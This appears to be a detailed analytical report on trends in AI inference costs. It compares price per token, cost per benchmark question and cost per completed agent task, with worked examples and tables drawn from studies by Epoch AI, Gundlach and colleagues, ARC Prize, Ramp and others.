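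Epoch AI has since become more cautious. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes the finding only as a fall of more than 10× in the price per token at equal performance. A footnote in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the study less than ideal evidence on the cost of a given capability, because it leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer outputs have real value. The footnote adds that the study is probably unusually vulnerable to models that had seen the test questions or were tuned to the tests. The main text puts the fall at "very roughly" 5–10× a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found after they included the number of tokens used. When Roodman and Bye returned to the question for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), they measured the cost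 of reaching a benchmark score instead of the price per token.

### From the price of a token to the price of an answer

A customer pays for all the tokens an answer takes. Epoch AI's study tracked a weighted average of input and output prices at a fixed score, but did not hold the number of tokens fixed. Two models with the same score can use very different numbers of tokens, so the study excluded reasoning models. For a few trends among the other models, it compared the fall in the token price with the fall in the total cost of running the benchmark, and found similar rates. The largest gap was 400× a year for the token price against 200× for the total cost. The price per token was therefore a fair guide to the price of an answer for the chat models of 2023 and 2024.

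A reasoning model with a lower list price per token often costs more to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics and programming. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times as much. The main cause was the difference in how many reasoning tokens the models generated. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more across all the tasks.

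We can calculate from the two percentages how many tokens would produce this result. Suppose for simplicity that each model has a single price for all its tokens, $10 per million for the expensive model and $2.20 per million for the cheap one. An answer that uses 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents on the expensive model. For the cheap model's answer to cost 12.2 cents, it must use about 55,000 tokens, or 5.5 times as many. At these prices, the cheap model saves money only if it uses less than about 4.5 times as many tokens as the expensive one.

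Token prices can also hide an improvement. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell by a factor of roughly 3, so each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. A method that keeps only models with cheaper tokens would have excluded GPT-5.2, even though its answers cost less.

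### How much text is in a token?

A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces, called tokens, from a vocabulary that the developer fixes before training the model. A vocabulary with more whole words produces fewer tokens for the same text. Developers choose their own vocabularies, so a million tokens is a different amount of text for different models, and the difference varies with the language and with whether the text is prose or code.

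PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, puts a token at roughly three to four characters. An archive of a million characters contains 250,000 tokens at four characters per token and about 333,000 at three, so reading it costs a third more in the second case at the same list price.

A new tokenizer can therefore change what customers pay without any change in list prices, or cancel out a change in them. Suppose a new version of a model splits text into 20% fewer tokens and the provider raises the price per token by 25%. The same document costs what it did before, but a chart of token prices shows a 25% rise. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, looked at three years of list prices and concluded that more efficient tokenizers had offset part of the rise in the price of leading models, though real costs were still going up. This is one investor's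 blog, and the size of the effect probably differs a lot between kinds of text. Forecasters could avoid the problem by pricing a fixed set of documents instead of a million tokens.

### Which tokens?

Output tokens cost 3.74 times as much as input tokens on average, according to *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post covering 1,752 price listings from 44 vendors. Caching saved 66% where it was available, but only about one listing in five included it.

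Anyone who reports a single price per token has to decide how to weight the different kinds of tokens. Appenzeller used the simple average of input and output prices. Epoch AI counted three input tokens for each output token, a convention it took from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Neither included cached tokens, which make up most of what many agents read. The table applies both conventions to the two price lists given earlier. Its last row uses the hypothetical job from the same passage.

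| Weighting | GPT-6 Astra, per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of input and output | $30.00 | $24.00 |
| Three input tokens to one output token | $20.00 | $16.00 |
| Job with mostly cached input | $2.38 | $1.37 |

The price of a GPT-6 Astra token varies by a factor of about 13 between the rows. If a firm moved its work from chat to agents, its average price per token could fall by 90% while its bill rose, even if no list price changed.

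The weighting of input and output prices affects the trend as well as the level. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that, among models anyone can download and run, input prices had fallen almost twice as fast as output prices. A series that gives more weight to input will therefore show a faster fall. Such a series suits a forecast about agents that read long files better than one about models that write long chains of reasoning.

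The price per token also depends on speed. According to N47, OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, with no change in the model's intelligence. Anyone publishing a price series therefore has to state which speed it follows.

### Prices in 2026

List prices both rose and fell during the year. In May, Tunguz reported that the prices of leading models had fallen and then risen again, that cheap models had also become more expensive, and that Google's prices were tripling each year. In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic also announced cuts.

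Longer records show prices falling more slowly than the two famous estimates do. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into price tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, or fell about 1.9× and 1.6× a year. Prices at a fixed quality could still have fallen much faster, because the models in each tier also improved. A buyer who always chooses the current year's mid-priced model gets part of the progress as a lower price and the rest as a better model.

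The best evidence on what customers pay comes from Ramp, a company whose platform handles business spending. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes a sample of more than 70,000 US businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price these businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of about 2.9 in a year. Another Ramp page gives an average of 72 cents for April, which would mean that nearly the whole fall happened within a month. The two averages may be weighted differently, and measuring from a peak exaggerates the trend in any case.

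YipitData, a data vendor with a different sample, found that the price per token fell only 6% in 2026 up to the date of its analysis, after falling 39% in the second half of 2025. It links the earlier fall to cheaper providers gaining customers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average price fell 44% as the developers xAI and Z.ai took a larger share.

The average price paid per token changes when providers change their prices and when customers switch models. Ramp attributes the recent fall to both, as providers cut prices and businesses told employees to use cheaper models by default. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. In April, according to Ramp, customers paid $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, and 62 cents for the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, the shift away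 from frontier models would lower the average by only roughly 4%, so price cuts, more caching and moves to the cheapest models must account for most of the recent fall.

Caching also complicates comparisons between providers. Ramp Economics Lab reported in November 2026 that the cached share of token usage at Google was less than half that at its peers, and took this as a sign that fewer people run agents on Google's models. Even if all providers had the same price list, Google's customers would pay more per token on average because they use the models differently.

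### Prices and the provider's costs

A price can fall because production gets cheaper or because the profit margin shrinks, and only the first can continue indefinitely. Suppose a provider's cost of producing a million tokens falls from $1 to 25 cents in two years, while competition pushes its price from $2 to 20 cents, which is below cost. The cost has fallen by a factor of 4 and the price by a factor of 10. A forecaster who extends both trends for two more years gets a cost of about 6 cents and a price of 2 cents, which would cover only about a third of the cost. If investors stopped covering the losses after the first two years, the price would have to rise by at least 25%.

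Providers seldom publish their costs, so researchers look for markets where price should be close to cost. Any company can host an open model, and hosts that charge much more than their costs should lose customers. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that model size explained about 90% of the variation in prices at Deep Infra, a cheap host. Models with about 70 billion parameters were priced at 20 to 36 cents per million tokens. This is within the 8 to 52 cents calculated earlier for such a model's chip time, which varies with how busy the chips are.

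Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used the same logic to separate efficiency from competition. They compared open models at the lowest price any host charged in mid-2025, so that old and new models ran on hardware from the same period. At a given quality, the cheapest open model was about 12× cheaper for each later year of release, while a regression on all the open models gave only 3–4×. They concluded that much of the 100× to 1,000× price drop seen in the wider market probably came from competition and other non-technical causes. Their method assumes that the cheapest host charges roughly what it costs to serve the model, though they acknowledge that even a low price may include a premium for fast responses.

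The large providers' own models are harder to judge. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, too soon after launch for better hardware to explain such a large cut. It may have started with a high margin, found savings in its software or accepted a loss to win customers, but we can't tell which from the price list. PitchBook states that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving the models, and that lenders fund the gap. Epoch AI looked for clear evidence that shrinking margins drove the earlier price falls and found none.

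Competition also affects providers unequally. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's customers paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens to OpenAI in September and 90 cents to Anthropic. OpenAI's average had fallen 38% since the start of August, and Anthropic's had fallen 22%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, infers that Anthropic probably has some power to charge more, though less than before. The article also reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to charge companies only for completed work, not for tokens. The provider would then pay for long reasoning and failed attempts, and would keep the savings from cheaper tokens until competitors forced it to pass them on.

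## How does the trend change when cost is counted per benchmark question?

The cost of a benchmark question is the number of tokens a model uses to answer it multiplied by the price per token, so it includes the long reasoning that the price per token leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by roughly 5–10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025, compared with Epoch AI's median of 50× a year for the price per token. Other estimates per question range from about 3× to more than 2,000× a year, largely because they use different starting models and fixed scores.

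### Pricing a whole exam

Gundlach and colleagues took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, always using the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which Epoch AI publishes, to get the cost of running the whole test. They did this for GPQA-Diamond (the science exam described earlier), a mock version of AIME (a US mathematics competition for school students) and SWE-bench Verified. They added another data point whenever a model's price changed, so GPQA-Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19.

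For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years + error

where logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so that going from 50% to 73% counts as much as going from 90% to 96%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs on the same date, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes over time. With base-10 logarithms, a β₂ of −0.725 means that the cost falls by a factor of 10^0.725, or 5.3, each year.

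The main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. If one model scores 60% for $1 and a later one scores 55% for $2, the later one is excluded, because nobody who cared only about this test would buy it. Developers also care about speed and other abilities, which may be why costs fell more slowly when all models were included.

| Benchmark | Annual fall on the frontier (90% interval) | Annual fall, all models (90% interval) |
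|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) |
| AIME (mock) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.68–32) | 1.6× (0.37–6.9) |

A factor below 1 means that costs rose. The frontier estimate for SWE-bench rests on 13 data points, and its interval runs from an annual cost increase of almost half to an annual 32-fold decrease. It therefore doesn't rule out zero progress on the benchmark that most resembles paid work. Even the GPQA-Diamond interval is wide for forecasting, since over three years it compounds to a fall of between 15× and 1,500×. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression treats several prices of the same model as independent observations.

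*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons for finding a slower fall in prices than Epoch AI did. It counts the extra tokens that newer models use, it leaves out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it fits each trend to almost ten times as many models. The first and third reasons are convincing. Epoch AI's fastest trend was fitted to only four models, so one launch could change it a lot. The second reason fits the evidence poorly, because Epoch AI's own data showed prices falling faster after January 2024 than before.

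The 5–10× estimate may also be somewhat low. The paper fits a second equation with the score on the left and the cost on the right. Solving it for cost gives a fall of about 16× a year on GPQA-Diamond and 29× on AIME. Both figures assume the logarithm of cost is base 10, the only base that makes the two sets of published coefficients agree. An ordinary regression attributes all the scatter to the variable on the left. But both variables scatter, since some models have lucky scores and others have high profit margins, so the true rate may well lie between the two estimates.

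### From open models to an algorithmic rate

Gundlach and colleagues again looked separately at open-weight models, whose prices should be close to cost, to find out how much of the fall is technical. On the frontier, the cost of reaching a given score with these models fell by 4.6× a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7× on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2× and 3.3×, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data, distillation (training a small model on a large one's answers) and mixture-of-experts designs.

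The factor of 1.43 comes from reading the hardware trend as a 30% yearly fall in cost, since 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. But the cited source, according to its title, reports a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5×, and Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% leaves about 3.1×. The result is close to 3× in each case. A more serious problem is that all three hardware figures count only arithmetic per dollar. Newer chips improved much more at generating tokens than at arithmetic, as the comparison of the GB300 and H100 showed, so part of the 3× may be hardware progress.

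The intervals are wide here too, at 1.5–6.8× a year for GPQA-Diamond and 1.4–7.9× for AIME. The rate also describes the best open models. Across all open models, before adjusting for hardware, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by only 1.2× a year, and the interval includes the possibility that it rose.

### Why record scores cost more each year

The cost of running the best-scoring model rose by 3–18× a year in the same data, even though the cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. Both trends can hold because record scores kept rising and higher scores cost more. Record scores on GPQA-Diamond rose by about 1 logit a year, the equivalent of going from 50% to 73%. By a rough calculation from the paper's tables, a score 1 logit higher cost about 25 times as much on any given date. After a year of falling costs, the new record therefore cost 25 ÷ 5.3, or about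 4.7 times, what the old one had cost. The cost per correct answer rose less, by about 3.2×, because the new record holder also got more questions right.

If the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year, a cost 4.7 times the old level takes about eleven months to return to it. A buyer who refuses to pay more than before would have to wait that long.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. Among models on the GPQA-Diamond frontier, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68, about half as much, at constant cost. Starting from 50%, a year of progress would raise a score to 79% with rising budgets and 66% with a fixed one. Budgets mattered less on the other two benchmarks, where holding cost constant reduced the yearly gain only from 2.6 to 2.2 logits on AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench. The researchers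 suggest that reinforcement learning, which need not make a model more expensive to run, helped more on those benchmarks.

The link between higher spending and half of the progress is only a correlation, and it applies to the wider frontier, not to the seven models that held the GPQA-Diamond record. For those seven, controlling for cost makes no difference to the yearly gain. Their costs and scores rose together, and seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from the effect of time.

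New models don't always cost less per question than old ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks, with fewer tokens. But each token cost 2.5 times as much, and Astra didn't use few enough tokens (less than 40% of Sol's) to be cheaper. Running the whole index on Astra cost $3,013, or $1.67 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The cost of a fixed level of capability didn't rise, because customers could still buy Sol.

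### Estimates that start when a problem is first solved

Erol and colleagues measured the cost of a correct answer from May 2024 to February 2025. For each problem, they took the cheapest option among the tested models and a human expert, then averaged these costs over the problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the average halved every 2.6 months, which is a 24.5-fold drop per year. On the 2024 AIME, it halved every 7.1 months, a 3.23-fold drop per year.

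Including the expert keeps the average cost finite when no model can solve a problem, but it also means the average can fall while the cost of the problems that AI solves rises. Suppose an expert charges $15 for each of ten problems, and a model can solve three of them for 1 cent each. The average cost is $10.50. If a new model then solves five more for 10 cents each, the average drops by a factor of 3.4, to about $3.05, although the average cost of the problems that AI solves has risen from 1 cent to nearly 7. Something similar happened on AIME, where a correct answer cost an average of $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and an expert, nearly all of it the expert's fee, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert.

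The halving times also apply to only part of the cost. The fitted curve is

cost = *a* × e^(−*bt*) + *c*

and only the first term shrinks. If the cost starts at $15 and the floor *c* is $5, a rate of 3.23× a year brings the total down to $8.10 after a year, which is a fall of only 1.9×. Anyone who applies the published rate to the whole cost will overstate the fall, and will overstate it more with every year.

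The study also found that without reasoning models, the AIME cost would have been about five times as high, even though these models' tokens were the most expensive. Asking a model three or four times and taking the most common answer didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six datasets, because the extra attempts raised cost proportionally more than they raised accuracy.

Costs fell faster on two coding benchmarks. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and a model has five rounds to write and improve its code for each. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task. By 2025, Llama 3.3 70B reached the same score for 0.14 cents per task. The cost of reaching a given score between 5% and 55% halved about every two months from July 2023 to August 2025. Halving times were similar on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages,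 over about a year of data.

Small differences in a two-month halving time compound into large differences in how much the cost falls each year. The table converts the halving times from three fits to annual factors. The fits use the same data and differ only in whether they treat the scatter as error in the cost, the date or both.

| Scatter treated as error in | WeirdML, annual fall | Aider Polyglot, annual fall |
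|---|---|---|
| Cost | 33× | 31× |
| Cost and date | 65× | 365× |
| Date | 146× | 3,200× |

Even the slowest of these is several times faster than the main estimates in *The Price of Progress*. One reason is that each WeirdML trend starts with the first model to reach a score. That model is often large and expensive, from a developer that wanted the record, so the cost drops steeply once anyone tries to reach the same score cheaply. WeirdML's series also uses summer 2025 prices for models released earlier. Closed models seldom change price, but hosts may have charged more for open models at first, in which case the series shows the cost falling too early.

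In the FrontierMath comparison mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million output tokens for a score that had taken o4-mini 43 million. The cost fell threefold in eight months, or about 5× a year, which is closer to the slower estimates. The number of tokens fell much faster, by about 25× a year, but GPT-5.2's higher token price cancelled most of that. The comparison covers only one pair of models, with the older one at high reasoning effort and the newer one at low, so it is a useful check on the other estimates but can't establish a trend.

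### ARC-AGI from $4,500 to 2 cents

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that use coloured grid puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, publishes the cost per task along with the score. These figures start in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the test within a $10,000 budget, and 87.5% at much higher cost.

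| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, low compute | 75.7% | about $26 |
| December 2024 | o3, high compute | 87.5% | $4,500 |
| About December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The $4,500 and the two rows after it come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The $26 is $4,500 divided by 172, because BusinessGhana's *OpenAI s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the high setting used 172 times as much computation as the low one.

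Vahdati and colleagues put the fall in cost per task from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro at 390× in one year, but attribute most of it to fewer parallel attempts. According to BusinessGhana, o3's high setting made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, so a single attempt cost about $4.40, less than half of what GPT-5.2 Pro cost per task a year later. Developers can make the saving from eliminating those repeated attempts only once. The starting cost is also an estimate, which ARC Prize revised upwards. Gundlach and colleagues use about $3,000, which would reduce the fall to about 260×.

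DeepSeek's model has since beaten o3's best score for 2 cents a task, a 225,000-fold drop in cost in 19 months, or more than 2,000× a year. Measured from o3's low setting, the drop is about 1,300×, or roughly 90× a year, even though both comparisons start with the same model and end at the same point.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, was released in March 2025. Later that year, a system from the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro revise its own solutions scored 54% at $30 per task. In July 2026, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at 4 cents per task, a 750-fold drop in cost.

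ARC Prize's yearly competition instead limits the computation and lets the score vary. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents of computation per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with twelve hours on four L4s, which are small data-centre chips. The rise from 24% to 91% is a gain of 3.5 logits in a year, about five times the constant-cost gain on GPQA-Diamond. But the entrants built their systems for these puzzles, so the gain is weak evidence of how fast general models improve on a fixed budget.

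The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with interactive games, where the software around the model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra at high effort scored 54.8% for $40,705 with the standard software. With software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. With the standard software, running the model at higher effort also cost less, because it finished the games in fewer moves. If the software changes between two dates in a cost series, savings from the software will look like savings from the model.

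### Which score to hold fixed

When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA-Diamond score, the cost fell 31× a year in the highest band and 1.7× in the lowest. Over three years, those rates compound to about 30,000× and 5×. They found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60% because the cost dropped suddenly, and they suspect competition caused the drop.

Part of the difference may be technical, since developers can distil a large model into a small one but have less room to shrink a model that is already tiny. Timing probably explains another part. The highest band contains only recent models, so its trend covers only the period soon after a score first becomes possible, when costs tend to fall fastest. On AIME, for instance, a 10-cent model matched the score a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

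A forecaster therefore shouldn't extend the highest band's rate for long. Suppose a new ability costs $10 per question. If the cost fell 31× a year, it would be about 1 cent after two years. If the decline slowed to 5.3× in the second year, the cost would be about 6 cents.

Scores near 100% cause a different problem, because a few answers can move the logit a lot. On a test of 200 questions, going from 194 to 196 correct answers adds about as much on the logit scale as going from 100 to 120. At the rough factor of 25 per logit, those two extra answers would correspond to almost four times the cost in the regression, though they could easily be luck or errors in the answer key. A saturated test also can't measure further improvement. Faisal describes ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated and reports that a fourth version is due in early 2027. A record-cost series then has to switch to the new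 test, whose scores have no fixed relation to scores on the old one.

### Contaminated and distilled models

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, which takes fewer tokens and less ability than working it out. Developers can also tune a model to a type of question without having seen the exact questions. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement within each version of ARC-AGI comes from better reasoning and how much from contamination or tuning.

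These biases don't always distort the trend. If contamination raised every model's score by the same number of logits, the measured cost of a given score would be too low at every date, but it would fall at the right speed. The measured fall is too fast only if newer or cheaper models benefit more. There is some reason to think they do. Old questions have had longer to spread online, and developers make some cheap models by distilling larger ones. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may be partly an artefact.

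The effect could be large. Suppose a cheap new model scores 70% on a test but does only as well on unfamiliar questions as a model that scores 60%. If cost rises 25× per logit, those ten points correspond to a cost difference of about 4×. If the older model it replaces had no such advantage, a measured 5.3× fall in cost over a year would be a real fall of about 1.3×.

Scores on a second test give some evidence that DeepSeek did not tune its model only to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored slightly below GPT-5.2 Pro on ARC-AGI-1 (89.0% against 90.5%) but above it on the newer ARC-AGI-2 (61.4% against 54.2%). If DeepSeek had tuned only to the older puzzles, we would expect the opposite. The evidence is weak because both tests use the same puzzle format and ARC-AGI-2 had been out for 16 months by then, long enough for a developer to train on similar puzzles.

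Purpose-built systems are the extreme case. Vahdati and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It costs very little to run but can't write a letter or fix a program. Including it in a fixed-capability series would sharply lower the cost of a 45% score without changing the cost of a general model with that score.

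## What does a completed agent task cost?

An agent can finish one task for about a cent, or for more than $60. In measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026, a customer-support agent cost 1 cent per ticket (Martin, 2026, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*). A coding agent in the same article spent $19 per attempt on very hard tasks and succeeded at 31% of them, which works out to more than $60 per completed task. The two models' token prices differ far less than this. Most of the gap comes from how many tokens the agents used and how often they failed.

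### One attempt, round by round

Suppose an agent works for 40 rounds to fix a bug. It starts with 12,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the bug report, and rereads its whole history in every round. The token counts below are invented, but the phases and their shares of the rounds roughly follow what Bai and colleagues found in runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Phase | Rounds | Tokens added to the history | Input tokens read |
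|---|---|---|---|
| Setup: plan, reproduce the bug | 4 | 6,000 | 57,000 |
| Explore: search and read files | 12 | 48,000 | 480,000 |
| Fix: edit and debug | 13 | 26,000 | 1,014,000 |
| Validate: run tests | 7 | 21,000 | 707,000 |
| Close out: clean up, summarise | 4 | 4,000 | 458,000 |
| Total | 40 | 105,000 | 2,716,000 |

The last four rounds add almost nothing to the history, but the agent reads nearly as many tokens in them as in the twelve rounds of exploration because the history is already over 110,000 tokens long.

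Only 116,000 of the 2.7 million input tokens are new, and the provider bills the rest at the cached price. Storing new tokens for reuse costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store them for five minutes, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the same 25% premium for GPT-6 Astra.

| | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2,600,000 | $0.52 | $2.60 |
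| New input, including storage | 116,000 | $1.16 | $1.45 |
| Output | 26,800 | $1.07 | $1.34 |
| One attempt | | $2.75 | $5.39 |

Without caching, the attempt would cost $22.80 on Fable 5.2. Rereading the history makes up 48% of the bill at OpenAI's prices but 19% at Anthropic's, where a cached token costs a fortieth as much as a new one.

Long tool outputs cost more the earlier they arrive. If a tool returns a 10,000-token log in round 5, the agent reads it again in 34 later rounds, and the log costs about 47 cents in total at OpenAI's prices. The same log returned in round 35 costs about 17 cents.

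Slow tools can also raise the cost. Martin warns that if a tool runs longer than the cache lasts, the next request has to store the whole history again. With 100,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2, that costs $1.00 instead of $0.02, so one slow test run would raise the cost of this attempt by more than a third.

Failed tests send the agent back to editing. If it needs five more rounds of fixing and three more of testing before it finishes, the number of rounds rises by 20%, but the input it reads rises by 38% because the extra rounds come when the history is longest. The attempt then costs $3.42 on Fable 5.2.

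Some attempts fail because the agent runs out of time or submits a wrong repair. If every attempt costs $2.75, a completed task costs $5.50 at a 50% success rate and $11.01 at 25%. If, more realistically, the failures are the attempts with the extra rounds and cost $3.42 each, while successes cost $2.75, a completed task costs $6.17 at 50% and $13.01 at 25%.

### What recorded runs add

The study by Bai and colleagues, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and several other institutions, covers 16,000 runs. Its main finding is that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as code chat or code reasoning. More precisely, they use 1,200 times as many as chat, as already mentioned, and 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem that the model answers in one go. However, the chats come from a 2023 dataset, and nobody in them asked for a tested repair to a large program. The ratio therefore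 compares different jobs and doesn't show how many more tokens an agent would use for work that a chat could do.

In the Sonnet 4.5 runs, cached input was the largest cost in every phase. As the example shows, that result depends on the price list, and it may not hold for models with very cheap cached tokens.

On average, the most expensive attempt at a task cost twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. Average use differed between tasks by up to 7 million tokens. A cost measured on a few runs is therefore weak evidence, especially for hard tasks, where repeated runs differed most.

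Human judgments of a task's difficulty only roughly predict its cost. Developers had estimated how long each repair task would take a professional. The rank correlation between those estimates and token use was 0.32, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

Token use depended on the model, even on easy tasks. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved. On the 100 tasks that none of them solved, the models mostly used more tokens than on the solved ones. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more, and Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. The agents seem unable to reliably detect when they can't solve a task and stop.

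Bai and colleagues also asked the agents to inspect each task and estimate their own token use before starting. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, so the best estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation. Every model guessed too low. Producing the estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models. Most of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may predict better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports that a cheap probe can help predict the cost of a new task, and that clearer task descriptions substantially reduced token use on some tasks.

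A provider that sells thousands of similar tasks needs to know their average cost, not the cost of each one, just as an insurer doesn't need to know whose house will burn down. So it seems too strong to call poor prediction the "fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing for agents", as Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the study, does in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026). The harder problem is that customers who pay a fixed price per result have a reason to send their most difficult tasks.

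### Ranking models by token price and by task cost

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same list prices for input and output tokens, but Fable's cached tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's, so Fable should be cheaper going by list prices. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give the average cost of tokens per task on version 5.0 of the firm's Intelligence Index, which now consists mostly of agent work and other long tasks.

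| Model | Effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 43 | $1.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Low | 38 | $4.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Xhigh (one below max) | 50 | $10.85 |

Fable costs 1.7 times as much per task as Astra in the two higher-effort rows and scores lower. It generated 110 million output tokens on the index, and Astra generated 54 million. Both companies have since released successors. Fable 5.2's prices are 20% lower than Fable 5.1's, which would lower the $10.85 to $8.68 if Fable 5.2 used the same number of tokens.

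A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports Artificial Analysis data in which Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2.29 per task and Claude Opus 4.8, whose tokens are more expensive, costs $1.97. Sonnet 5's predecessor cost about $1.20. On two benchmarks of office work, Sonnet 5 took about three times as many rounds as its predecessor.

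A model with more expensive tokens can also cost no more per task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two cost about the same per task on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, and Astra scored 2 points higher, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Astra must therefore have used far fewer tokens per task.

These figures change with the test, even for the same model. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a cost of $2.72 per task for Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort. On version 5.0 of the index, the same model costs $10.85 per task at the same setting and token prices, because the tasks are different. Between the two versions, Fable 5.1 also went from leading Astra by 5 points to trailing it by 7. A chart that joined the two versions would show costs quadrupling within three months. The series also has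 an earlier break in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report cached tokens and their effect on cost.

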